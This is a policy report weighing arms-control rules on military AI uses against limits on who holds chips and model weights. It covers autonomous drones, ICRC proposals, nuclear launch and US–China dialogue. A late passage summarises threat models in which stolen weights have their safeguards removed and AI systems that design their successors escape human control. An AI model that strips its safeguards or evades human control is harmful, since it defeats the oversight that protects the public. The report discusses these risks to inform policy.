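# Arms control for military AI: regulating uses or controlling the spread of capabilities

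## What arms control can restrict, and what military AI consists of

Arms control refers to limits that states agree to place on the weapons they develop, hold, transfer or use. It differs from disarmament because the parties usually keep weapons and aim only to limit their rivalry. Governments have sought such limits to avoid the cost of an arms race, to make a crisis less likely to end in war, and to reduce the suffering of soldiers and civilians when war occurs.

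Artificial intelligence became an arms control issue mainly through weapons that pick their own targets, which diplomats have discussed in Geneva since 2014. The subject now also includes software that recommends targets, sifts intelligence, attacks computer networks or plans supply convoys. To limit the dangers, states can agree on what armed forces may do with AI. They can also restrict who has the chips, models and know-how behind it.

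### Where an agreement can take hold

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, groups arms control measures by stage in a weapon's life. The first stage is access to the technology. Under the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them, and inspectors check that nuclear material in their civilian plants stays in civilian use. Development and production come next. States that joined the 1997 treaty against antipersonnel landmines may not develop, make or stockpile them, though they may still own explosives and detonators.

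An agreement can also allow a weapon but cap the numbers held. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 did this for the battleships and aircraft carriers of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. Finally, an agreement can restrict a weapon's use in war. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 forbade its parties to use poison gas against one another but left them free to manufacture and store it.

One agreement can cover several of these points, as the landmine treaty does by forbidding both use and production. It also does not have to be a treaty. The Australia Group, an arrangement dating from 1985 to block exports of materials for chemical and biological weapons, is informal and not legally binding. For military AI, the United Nations Secretary-General has recommended considering the whole life of a system, from design through deployment to decommissioning.

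AI does not fit this scheme well because it is not a weapon. CNAS compares it to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and likens a pledge of "no AI" in war to a late nineteenth-century pledge not to industrialise. States did then negotiate over particular industrial products, such as submarines, gas shells and expanding bullets. To do the same with AI, negotiators need to know what its products are and what goes into them.

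### Chips, weights and data

Most current AI systems learn from examples. A developer feeds data, such as labelled photographs, into a model, which is a large mathematical function. The training program compares the model's output with the right answer and repeatedly adjusts the numbers inside the model, called weights, until errors become rare. The weights fit in a file, and anyone who copies the file can run the model or retrain it for a new purpose with much less effort than the original training took. Some developers publish the file. Anyone can download and run such an open-weight model, and the developer has no practical way to recall it.

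Compute is the processing power needed to train and run models, and specialised chips supply it. Training a large language model can occupy thousands of chips in a data centre, while a small vision model, once trained, runs on a single cheap board.

Russia shows how a state with little compute can still develop military AI. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026) describes a national plan to raise computing capacity from 0.073 to 1 exaflop by 2030, an exaflop being a billion billion calculations per second. Russian developers adapt open-weight models from abroad for government and military work rather than trying to build the most advanced models from scratch. The models they adapt include Llama and Mistral from Western companies and Qwen and DeepSeek from Chinese ones.

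Besides a model, an AI weapon needs sensors such as cameras or radar, ordinary software to connect the model's output to the flight controls, and a platform such as a drone, a vehicle or a missile. Much of the electronics is commercial. Among 705 AI-relevant components from Russian unmanned systems, Bondar found that companies headquartered in the United States had made 57 percent of the processors and 69 percent of the memory. Russia therefore relies on these companies' products, though the figures do not show who sold them to Russia. In August 2026 Ukrainian intelligence identified an Nvidia Jetson Orin in a new Russian missile, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence identifies AI module in new Russian missile* (2026). Nvidia describes the product as a compact computing module for computer vision, robotics and autonomous machines.

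### The main military applications

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This closely follows the definition in *Frequently asked questions* by the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, and the US Department of Defense has a similar one. Such a weapon need not contain AI. Since the 1970s, shipboard guns have been able to fire at incoming missiles on their own, using radar and fixed criteria. AI lets a weapon recognise objects in a cluttered scene, so a drone can find a truck among trees after jamming has cut its radio link.

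*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes how Ukrainian firms build such functions. They train small models on small datasets, often with open-source vision software, and load them onto compact chip modules that fit many kinds of drone or gun turret. One firm's vision modules cost roughly $70 each, the Kyiv Independent reported. CSIS found that with autonomous navigation, the share of drone strikes that succeed rose from about 10–20 percent to about 70–80 percent. The study relies largely on interviews with Ukrainian officials and with manufacturers, who have products to sell, and its figures do not come from controlled trials.

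In the Ukrainian systems that CSIS examined, a person still made the decision to attack. Russia has probably gone further. Bondar concludes that it has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous drone, the V2U, in combat. Ukrainian technicians who examined intercepted V2Us found enough onboard computing to run recognition software but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control them. Observers also saw the drones choose targets independently and fly in coordinated groups, apparently using visual markings. Bondar's conclusion is inferred from missing hardware and behaviour, and the technical analysis comes from Russia's enemy, but both kinds of evidence support it.

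A decision-support system leaves the formal decision with a person. According to the ICRC's *We cannot let AI be deployed on battlefield without oversight and regulation*, such a system combines data from many sources in seconds and recommends whom or what to attack, or whom to detain. It usually has no platform of its own and consists of servers, one or more models, data from other systems and a screen. *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications for International Peace* (Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues, 2025) describes planning software that tries out courses of action within limits that human operators set, for instance on area, time and tolerance for collateral damage.

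Intelligence analysis supplies much of that data. It uses vision models for satellite and drone images and language models for text. The Ukrainian tool Griselda, for example, extracts intelligence from group chats and intercepted Russian communications. Cyber operations need only models, code and access to a network, not a platform or physical sensors. Defenders use AI to monitor their networks and respond to intrusions, and attackers can use it to work on a larger scale.

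Command systems connect these functions by carrying information up to commanders and orders down to units. In nuclear forces, they consist of warning sensors, communication links and the procedures through which leaders would decide on a launch and transmit the order. As Persi Paoli and colleagues acknowledge, any detailed account of AI in these systems is partly speculative because of secrecy. Several nuclear-armed states have declared that they have no plans to bring AI into nuclear decision-making.

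Away from the fighting, armed forces use AI for maintenance, supply, training and recruitment, often with civilian products that they have merely adapted.

### Use rules and capability controls

A use rule limits how armed forces build AI into weapons and command systems or use it in war, without restricting the underlying technology. One example is a promise that only a human will decide to launch a nuclear weapon. Capability controls, such as a ban on selling advanced chips to a rival, limit who may hold or build the chips, models, data or know-how used to make military AI.

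Some measures are hard to classify as either use rules or capability controls. This report counts a measure as a use rule if a party that complies may still hold the same chips and the same model for other purposes. A ban on possessing drones that hunt people without an operator is a use rule by this test, because a state that obeys it can keep all its chips, models and engineers and promises only not to build that weapon. The ban does limit what a state may own, however, so the life-cycle scheme places it with the landmine treaty, well before use in war. A broader ban that CNAS discusses, on all small armed drones regardless of their software, is also a use rule for the same reason.

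The word "capability" can be misleading here. In September 2026, government experts meeting under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted a report on autonomous weapons by consensus, according to a transcript from the preparations for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The experts characterise such weapons by what a system "is capable of", not by what it was designed to do, as the chair explained in a United Nations session before the adoption. Capability in that sense is a property of the finished weapon, so a rule built on the experts' wording would still regulate use.

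A hypothetical example shows what each kind of limit would affect. A company trains a vision model to find and classify objects in images, and publishes the weights. A parcel firm retrains the model on pictures of its boxes and uses it with a camera above a conveyor belt to control a flap that sends each parcel down the right chute. An arms maker retrains the same weights on pictures of armoured vehicles and loads them onto a small module that steers a drone into anything the model classifies as an armoured vehicle. An army runs the model on servers to analyse hours of reconnaissance footage, combines the results with radio intercepts and a list of priorities, and gives an officer a ranked list of vehicles to attack. The calculations are much the same in all three cases, but the training pictures, the surrounding data and the equipment that receives the output differ.

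| Limit | Parcel sorter | Drone | Target list |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person must approve every attack (use rule) | No effect | An operator must confirm the target | The officer must approve each strike; how carefully depends on the wording |
| No state may possess drones that attack without an operator (use rule) | No effect | Unlawful in this form | No effect |
| Exports of chips above a set performance need a licence (capability control) | Affected if the firm imports such chips | Probably no effect, since a small chip is enough | Affected if the army imports such chips for its servers |
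| Developers may not publish or transfer the weights without permission (capability control) | Affected | Affected, unless the maker already has a copy | Affected, unless the army already has a copy |

Neither use rule restricts the parcel firm, but applying them requires finding out how the drone and its operator work together. The capability controls apply before anyone has built a weapon, so they can also restrict the parcel firm. If regulators raise the chip threshold to spare ordinary businesses, they also exempt the drone.

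### What the law of war already requires

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in armed conflict, applies to AI as it does to every other means of fighting. It imposes three duties that apply to any attack. One of them, distinction, requires attackers to tell combatants and military objectives from civilians and civilian objects, and to target only the former. As an example of how software might fail at this, Persi Paoli and colleagues describe a surveillance system that may mistake a civilian man for a fighter because most combatants in its training data are men.

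Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker anticipates. Software could help by combining data on blast radius, population density and timing, but no formula determines how much harm is excessive. The duty of precaution requires attackers to do what is feasible to check the target, to choose means and timing that spare civilians, and to call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

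The ICRC stresses that humans, not machines, remain legally responsible for meeting these duties. A rule on the use of AI can spell out what the duties require of a commander who relies on software, or it can add new ones. None of the three duties governs who may own a chip or a model. They apply only in armed conflict, but some armed forces police borders or fight organised crime in peacetime and may use the same systems for that work.

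### Verification and enforcement

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Inspectors do this under the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention. In the SALT I agreements of 1972, which limited nuclear missile launchers, the United States and the Soviet Union relied on their own means, such as satellite images. The Washington Naval Treaty had no provision for verification. CNAS suggests this may be because states could see for themselves when a rival built a large warship. Software can't be seen from outside, so a bomb with advanced recognition software may look exactly like one without it.

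Enforcement is what the other parties do once they conclude that someone has cheated. They can impose sanctions or, as the Biological Weapons Convention allows, complain to the UN Security Council. They can also stop complying themselves. Britain, France and the Soviet Union, for example, declared that the Geneva Protocol would cease to bind them if an enemy broke it.

Any such response takes time to organise, so breakout time matters. This is the time a state needs to go from compliance to a militarily useful violation. Extra missiles or a new uranium enrichment plant take months or years to build. If only a few lines of code make a drone wait for its operator's approval, breakout may take no longer than a software update.

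## The case for regulating military uses

Supporters of regulating military uses argue that hospitals, banks and factories use the same AI technology as armies, so states cannot withhold it from a rival's army without giving up much of its civilian value. They say the harm comes from particular applications, such as software that could start a nuclear war or drones that hunt people. States can name these applications, and even rivals have reasons to avoid some of them. Supporters conclude that an agreement should restrict these applications but not the chips and models.

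### Horowitz and Kahn on AI and nuclear technology

The fullest argument against withholding AI is *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), an essay for the website AI Frontiers by Michael Horowitz of the Council on Foreign Relations and Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and others had called for an international body to govern AI, and had pointed to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which carries out the inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) had already argued that the nuclear model would suit AI badly.

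Horowitz and Kahn think the nuclear comparison fails partly because AI applies so widely. Nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy, and the most important geopolitical use of nuclear fission is the bomb. AI has uses in almost every sector, and anyone can download, copy and modify many advanced models. They expect most applications to be commercial, or to be military tools other than weapons, such as decision support. Controls on the technology itself would therefore mainly restrict people who are not building weapons. However, some decision-support tools recommend whom to attack, so a military application can do serious harm without being a weapon.

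AI also lacks what Horowitz and Kahn call an excludable input, meaning a necessary resource that its holders can keep from others. A nuclear chain reaction needs plutonium or enriched uranium, and both are scarce. The nearest equivalent for AI is compute. The Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Horowitz and Kahn accept that this supply chain is concentrated but expect that to be temporary, because Chinese companies have strong economic reasons to catch up. They also cite reports of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Better algorithms can improve performance without better chips, and companies have commercial reasons to distribute their trained models widely. RAND, a US research organisation, compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and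 likewise found that physical and non-physical assets pose different problems.

The last difference is that the strategic value of nuclear weapons is close to binary, since even an old and crude one transforms a state's position. The value of AI, like that of machine guns or aircraft carriers, is continuous and depends on how well the technology performs. A nuclear agreement can therefore set its limit at possession of the bomb, while negotiators of an AI agreement would have to choose a level of performance and keep revising it.

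Horowitz and Kahn describe the nuclear nonproliferation regime as essentially an export cartel, which works only if its members control something others cannot get elsewhere. They accept that export controls can give a state time before competitors catch up. But if open models slightly behind the best ones are good enough for autonomous systems, intelligence, maintenance and logistics, a state has much less need for chips under export controls.

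One proposal is for governments to upgrade the bodies that already regulate each field instead of creating an "IAEA for AI". Its examples are the US Food and Drug Administration, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. All of these manage the safe use of things that many states and people already have. They don't fit war well, though. The Food and Drug Administration has no authority over weapons, and the aviation organisation's founding treaty exempts military aircraft. The law of the sea comes closer to a military use rule, because it governs how warships may pass through another state's waters without limiting who may own them.

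The essay gives good reasons to doubt that states could restrict access to AI as they have tried to restrict access to plutonium, but it does not establish that rules on military use would work. Someone could accept all three differences and still conclude that states can control neither the technology nor how armies use it. The case for use rules therefore also depends on whether states can isolate the dangerous applications and want to avoid them.

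### Dangers that come from the application

States have restricted uses of a general technology before. Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that none of the agreements on industrial-age weapons between 1868 and 1936 tried to stop the spread of chemistry or the internal combustion engine.

A more recent model is the ban on blinding lasers, a protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It forbids the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. It sets no limit on a laser's power, so armies can still measure distances with lasers and surgeons can operate with them. Because the protocol addresses the intended use, its drafters did not have to predict how lasers would develop. According to Lamberth and Scharre, the ban has succeeded so far.

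In *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025), Rajan, Badman and colleagues propose regulating only lethal autonomous weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions. They associate these weapons with unexpected escalation, poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings and weaker human oversight. They also want to protect research. A narrow definition would leave a computer vision laboratory outside the rules, even though an arms maker might later use its results.

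How an army uses a model also affects the danger. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that the military consequences of AI depend more on organisations than on any individual model. Two armies could have identical software for ranking targets. If one trains its officers to question the ranking and gives them time to do so, while the other rewards speed, the second will probably make more mistakes. A limit on who may hold the software would not distinguish between the two armies.

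### Where rivals have a common interest

Lamberth and Scharre argue that states weigh a weapon's military value against how horrible it seems, which includes the suffering it causes and the instability it creates. States resist limits on weapons that give them a decisive advantage. Agreement should therefore be most likely on applications that add little military value and endanger everyone.

Perry World House suggests that agreement on military AI may be easier to reach in the nuclear domain than in other areas. China warned in a 2021 position paper that military AI could worsen strategic miscalculation and escalate conflicts, and Lonergan's *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) finds that the United States shares the concern about nuclear decisions. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026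 that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

The common interest is weaker for drones. An army that depends on autonomy to get through jamming will not give it up easily. Lamberth and Scharre observe that weapons may be easier to ban before armed forces have built them into their arsenals. If Russia has fielded a fully autonomous drone, as the evidence suggests, the opportunity to ban such drones early is already shrinking.

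### Human control over nuclear launch

The simplest proposal is that only a human may decide to use a nuclear weapon. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping endorsed this principle in November 2024. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* defends it by imagining that the Cold War superpowers had let AI decide whether to launch. A system trained on the doctrines and procedures of the time might have misjudged a crisis that the leaders survived. This thought experiment cannot show how often software would err, and humans also make mistakes. But nobody can reverse a nuclear launch, so even a rare error would be catastrophic.

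An analysis from the John Quincy Adams Society (2025), a US foreign policy group, recommends that Congress also require human oversight of nuclear decisions in federal law.

Most governments give up little by accepting the rule, which makes it easy to accept but also limits its effect. Perry World House notes that governments have readily disavowed algorithms that launch weapons on their own, though they have made no formal commitment to renounce them. A leader could still decide within minutes to launch because an AI system warned of incoming missiles. That would satisfy the rule's requirement that a human make the decision, even though the software had determined what the leader believed.

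### The Red Cross proposal

Since a May 2021 position paper, the ICRC has called for two bans on certain autonomous weapons and restrictions on all others. In a 2026 advocacy paper, it wrote that it aims to prevent the use of the most unacceptable autonomous weapons, not to ban all of them. It is concerned that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target and may not know what it is.

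One ban would cover unpredictable weapons, which the ICRC defines as those whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. A commander who cannot foresee what a weapon will hit has no way to judge whether it will distinguish soldiers from civilians, or whether the expected harm is excessive.

A treaty banning unpredictable autonomous weapons would have to define "unpredictable", because the definition determines how many weapons it outlaws. In a joint appeal, the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president gave the example of weapons controlled by machine learning, which they called "fundamentally unpredictable software which writes itself", according to Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Taken literally, that would include cheap drones that use small vision models, since these models learn from examples.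 However, most such models stop changing when training ends, and developers can test them. A narrower definition would ban only weapons whose behaviour remains uncertain after testing in the conditions where an army plans to use them.

The other ban would cover weapons that target people directly. An ICRC expert said these weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026). Better software would not remove this ethical objection. In practice, a sensor may also fail to recognise that a soldier has surrendered or is badly wounded, and is therefore protected from attack.

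All remaining autonomous weapons would face limits on what they target, where and for how long they operate, and how much force they use. People would also have to be able to supervise them and switch them off. In August 2026 the ICRC again asked states to confine targets to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks. The law of war also allows attacks on civilian objects that an enemy uses for military purposes. A farmer's lorry becomes a lawful target when it carries ammunition and may stop being one once unloaded. Under the ICRC's limit, a person would have to make that judgement.

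Limits on time and area keep the conditions of an attack close to those the commander assessed. Suppose the commander checks a road at noon and finds only armoured vehicles. A drone that then searches the road for ten minutes will probably find the same traffic. If it searches the whole district until evening, it may encounter a column of refugees that nobody knew about. In a 2019 working paper, the ICRC noted that civilian safety standards for industrial robots, aircraft autopilots and self-driving cars also set strict requirements for supervision, reliability and operating conditions.

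Many existing weapons would probably be allowed. A ship's gun that fires at incoming missiles attacks objects that are military by nature, within a small area and usually under supervision. The ban concerns what a weapon targets, so it would rule out a drone that recognises and attacks individual soldiers. A drone that attacks tanks could be allowed with tight enough limits, even though its strike would kill the crew.

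The ICRC considers the text that government experts drafted in Geneva a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, but said in an August 2026 working paper that the text still lacks several critical elements. In December, the ICRC's law and policy blog published *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), which calls on states to revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel systems.

### Duties of testing

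A vision model can perform well on images like those it learned from and badly on others. If its developer trained it on pictures of tanks in summer fields, it may overlook tanks in snow or mistake farm machinery for them. A testing requirement would oblige armed forces to measure such errors in realistic conditions before they use a weapon, and to test again after they change the software or move the weapon to a new region. Commanders would also need to know the results, since a low error rate in one setting does not reliably predict the rate in another.

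This rule requires less trust than the others, because an army benefits from knowing whether its own weapons work. Horowitz and Kahn list weapons testing among the fields where governments already have institutions and policies. Perry World House adds that AI's commercial origins have made some testing practices public, so negotiators could refer to them without exposing secret programmes. But an enemy will look for disguises and decoys that the testers did not think of, and a system that passes every test may still be used in an unlawful attack.

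### Paired proposals from the United States and China

In September 2026 the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published *Advancing human control of military AI*, which presents side by side the proposals of an American expert, Melanie Sisson of Brookings, and a Chinese expert, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. Both had taken part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019.

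Sisson argues that only humans should have the authority to begin an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) explains that an autonomous system could malfunction, exceed its instructions or fall under someone else's control. The country under attack might have only minutes to judge whether its rival had ordered it.

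Jiang proposes that AI should never decide independently to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attack nuclear command systems. He also wants protections for energy, finance and healthcare, a common definition of "meaningful human control" and a military hotline for AI incidents. In a May 2026 policy brief, he had discussed how AI worsens "entanglement", the links between nuclear forces and other systems. If the same satellites or networks serve both nuclear and conventional forces, an attack on the conventional forces can look like preparation for a nuclear strike.

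Both experts want to keep autonomous cyberattacks away from nuclear command. As described, neither proposal would forbid a cyberattack that a human orders, so the proposals would mainly reduce the chance of an accidental attack.

China may not answer the hotline in time. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University points out that Chinese officials did not answer American calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. She explains that they wait for the top leadership to decide on a response, which can take days. An automated exchange of cyberattacks would be over long before they answered.

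Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals, but they fit China's position that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers. China faces export controls on chips, so it has an obvious reason to prefer rules on use, and its support for such rules may reflect economic interests as well as concern about war. The United States pursues both rules on use and export controls. In the week of the Trump–Xi agreement, its Commerce Department also moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

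### A binding treaty or voluntary norms

Supporters of rules on use disagree about the legal form. The ICRC, Human Rights Watch and the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) want a treaty. The campaign counts 130 countries in favour of one. The ICRC argues that binding rules would also help manufacturers, because knowing the requirements in advance could spare them costly redesigns and legal risks. But it wrote in 2021 that policy standards and guidance on good practice could complement new law.

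Others prefer to start with voluntary steps. Lonergan treats the US–Chinese dialogue and incident channel from September 2026 as confidence-building measures, which make rivals more transparent to each other without limiting their forces. She stresses that these steps are not arms control and include no way to verify or enforce compliance. Perry World House doubts that treaties are realistic as long as domestic politics in the nuclear powers could block ratification or keep negotiations from starting. In *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*, Yang (2026) reports that the director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research also considers a global convention unlikely soon and urges pragmatic dialogue.

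Historical evidence partly supports both sides. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that legal status has had little effect on whether limits succeed. States broke binding rules on gas in the First World War, while an informal arrangement to limit missile exports has had some success. These are selected cases, and Lamberth and Scharre also report evidence in favour of treaties, which help states agree on exactly where a limit lies. In democracies, domestic institutions also make a government somewhat more likely to keep to a treaty after an opponent has broken it.

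Blanchard argues in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that the dispute over a binding treaty has stalled the debate. The best form for an agreement probably depends on the rule it sets. Two governments can agree on a rule for nuclear launch in a joint statement, and each knows whom to hold to it. Limits on autonomous weapons would involve dozens of armies and many manufacturers, who need a common text to guide what they design and buy. A treaty is more useful for such limits, although it is also harder to reach.

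### How quickly a party could break the rules

Critics object that parties to a use rule keep the capabilities needed to break it, and may need only a software update to do so. *How to Prevent the Guernica of AI*, a study by the European think tank cep, therefore argues that Western reforms for meaningful human control are strategically defensible only alongside commitments that others can verify. Otherwise, a state that follows the rule may be slower in battle than a rival that only claims to.

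Supporters reply that states have kept to rules in war more because they feared retaliation in kind than because they were unable to cheat. Lamberth and Scharre cite James Morrow, who studied 48 wars between states from 1900 to 1991 and found that reciprocity was the key to compliance. But a state can only retaliate against a violation it notices. It will notice poison gas, but may not be able to tell whether a person approved a particular drone strike. Lamberth and Scharre suggest that agreements could regulate features that outsiders can observe, such as a drone's size or payload.

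Perry World House addresses the related worry that AI changes too fast for any agreement. It argues that armed forces take years to absorb a new technology into their training and routines, and that this pace matters more than the pace of research. The argument is convincing for command systems, which involve many people and procedures. It is much less convincing for a drone that can already attack on its own and is restricted only by software that requires approval first.

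The objection is therefore strongest where cheating would be both useful and undetectable, as with drones. It is weaker against the rule on nuclear launch, because a government that secretly handed the launch decision to software would endanger itself too. Some incentive to cheat remains even there, since a state that expects a surprise attack to kill its leaders might want retaliation to be automatic.

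### Armed groups outside the agreement

Insurgents and terrorists do not sign arms control treaties. The law of war already binds armed groups that are parties to a conflict, but a group that deliberately attacks civilians is unlikely to respect a limit on autonomous drones.

An agreement can still affect such groups through their suppliers. If states forbid the production and sale of anti-personnel autonomous weapons, a group that relies on a foreign government or a commercial arms maker will find them harder to get. Lamberth and Scharre also argue that an imperfect limit can be worthwhile. Chemical weapons have occasionally been used despite the ban, but most states reject them, and civilians are safer as a result.

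A group that builds its own drones from commercial parts would escape this pressure, but controls on advanced chips would probably not stop it either. The objection is stronger for systems that only a few companies can build, because restricting access might keep those systems from armed groups for a time.

### What "human control" means

Almost everyone who supports rules on military uses of AI wants humans to stay in control, but they mean different things by it. A policy brief for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (2025) notes that participants in the debate have used "human control", often "meaningful human control", alongside "human oversight" and "human judgement". Oversight may require only that someone watches and can step in, while judgement may be complete before the weapon is launched.

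Consider an officer who sends a drone to search ten square kilometres for an hour and attack any tank that its software recognises. Once launched, the drone has no radio link. Whether the officer controls the attack depends on the definition:

| Meaning of "human control" | Does the attack comply? |
|---|---|
| A person decides to launch the weapon | Yes |
| A person limits its targets, area and time | Yes, if the limits let the officer foresee the effects |
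| A person can stop the weapon after launch | No |
| A person approves each target | No |

The Trump–Xi agreement leaves open whether humans must choose the targets. Bessent said that no "major" military operation should begin without human involvement, but a human could be involved in an operation in which a thousand drones choose their own targets. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

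In the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, American and Chinese experts decided to write parallel glossaries so that each side could see what the other meant. By October 2025 they had not agreed on a common glossary, and the American terms did not include "meaningful human control", according to Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025). Jiang calls for a shared definition because, he warns, both governments could otherwise use identical words to justify different degrees of autonomy.

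Even a clear definition may be hard to apply to decision-support systems. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, a Canadian policy brief, describes agency as distributed across many people, places and connected systems. For example, an analyst chooses the data, an engineer sets the threshold at which software flags a target, and an officer approves the result. The officer formally decides, but the other two have shaped the choice, and possibly none of them understands the whole process.

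One answer is to replace the phrase with specific requirements. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* draws on a 2020 report by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, which divides the necessary measures into limits on the weapon, controls on its operating environment, and rules for how people interact with it. The article adds that users must understand both the weapon and its surroundings, and that human decisions at earlier stages cannot substitute for control during use. By that standard, careful design would not make up for an officer's lack of influence over the attack. The ICRC has told the UN Secretary-General that human control should guide the drafting of a treaty even if the text does not list it as a requirement.

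A legal rule can work even if its terms are vague. Military lawyers apply the duty of proportionality, which is also imprecise. People outside humanitarian organisations also find the concept of meaningful human control usable. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), a law journal article by a US major, argues that the Department of Defense should adopt it. But open standards leave room for self-serving interpretation, especially in war. Lamberth and Scharre found that complete bans have generally fared better than rules that permit a weapon in some circumstances. This suggests that if states accept the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, they are more likely to keep it than the ICRC's limits on duration and area.

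### Systems that are dangerous before an army uses them

Some models could be dangerous before anyone builds them into a weapon. A thief could copy the weights of a model that is good at breaking into computer networks, or a model could help an amateur design a biological weapon. Both could happen without any army breaking a rule on how it uses AI.

Horowitz and Kahn accept that the second danger deserves attention, but in June 2025 they were unsure whether the risk was real. They add that AI is only one of several things that could help a country acquire such weapons. Another is having more physicists with doctorates, and governments do not regulate advanced degrees the way they regulate weapons. The analogy is weak in one important respect, because universities need years to train each physicist, whereas anyone with a model's weights can copy them quickly.

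They also consider whether a future "superintelligence" could give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make AI's strategic value binary after all. They reply that the concept is ambiguous and unproven, and that less advanced AI already has strategic value. The second point is right, but it does not remove the danger, because if one developer might gain a decisive lead, a rival would worry about the model's existence and not only its use in a weapon. By November 2026 Bessent was calling Chinese models "dangerous" because attackers were using them in cyberattacks, and he named the American technological lead as the best defence.

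Rules on use could address part of this problem. States could require their armed forces to test powerful models in isolation, secure the weights and keep such models off nuclear networks. Civilian regulators could place similar duties on companies, in line with the sectoral approach that Horowitz and Kahn prefer. These duties would bind only developers whose government enforces them, and they would come too late for a model whose weights had already leaked.

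## The case for limiting who holds the capabilities

Supporters of capability controls argue that whoever holds a model capable of great harm can turn it to a new purpose faster than anyone else can react. They would therefore act before any army uses the model, by limiting access to the chips needed to train it or to the file that contains its weights.

### Why limit access

A promise about use is hardest to keep in war, when keeping it may lead to deaths. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang describe how such a promise could fail without anyone openly breaking it. They expect armed forces to use AI in command decisions because it sorts battlefield data faster than officers can. The officer who is supposed to decide may end up just clicking "accept, accept, accept"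 on the AI's recommendations.

They also doubt that armies will give up hacking tools or autonomous systems, because armies want these capabilities. However, they make this argument against a voluntary halt to AI development, and it applies to any promise that nobody can verify, including a promise not to build something.

Turning a civilian model into a military one may require only retraining, whereas a state with a civilian reactor still needs a special plant to separate plutonium before it can build a bomb. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that whoever has a model's weights can remove its safeguards and strengthen its harmful abilities. Outsiders may have no chance to intervene after someone obtains the weights. This argument is more convincing for cyberattacks than for drones, which also need airframes, motors and explosives that states can restrict separately.

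Some groups will never sign an agreement, and a rule for armies would not restrain them. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000, although its members had limited expertise. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could help a similar group make an engineered virus, which would spread by itself. In March 2025 they reported that some advanced models without safeguards already performed above expert level on many virology tests. Growing and releasing a virus also takes materials and laboratory skill, so these scores do not show that a beginner could do it.

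The most capable systems may also endanger an owner who doesn't plan to attack anyone. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that current safety methods cannot guarantee that advanced models will behave reliably in military settings. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI that does AI research, in which each generation of systems designs the next until people lose control. They recall that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept a three-in-a-million risk that the first atomic test would ignite the atmosphere. They think a government afraid of losing an AI race might tolerate a risk of 10 percent or more. A rule that only humans may order attacks would not reduce this danger, because the danger arises during development.

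### Three aims of capability control

People who call for capability controls may want to hold back a rival state, keep dangerous AI from terrorists, or stop everyone from developing the technology further. These aims are easy to confuse because one tool, such as an export licence for chips, can serve all of them.

| Aim | Who goes without | Who keeps the capability | What the rival has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
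| Deny a rival | A competing state, such as China under US chip controls | The state that imposes the controls, and its allies | Nothing, and it will probably resist |
| Deny non-state groups | Terrorists and criminals | The major powers | Guard its own chips and models |
| Cap everyone | Every state and company | Nobody, above the cap | Accept the same limit and allow inspections |

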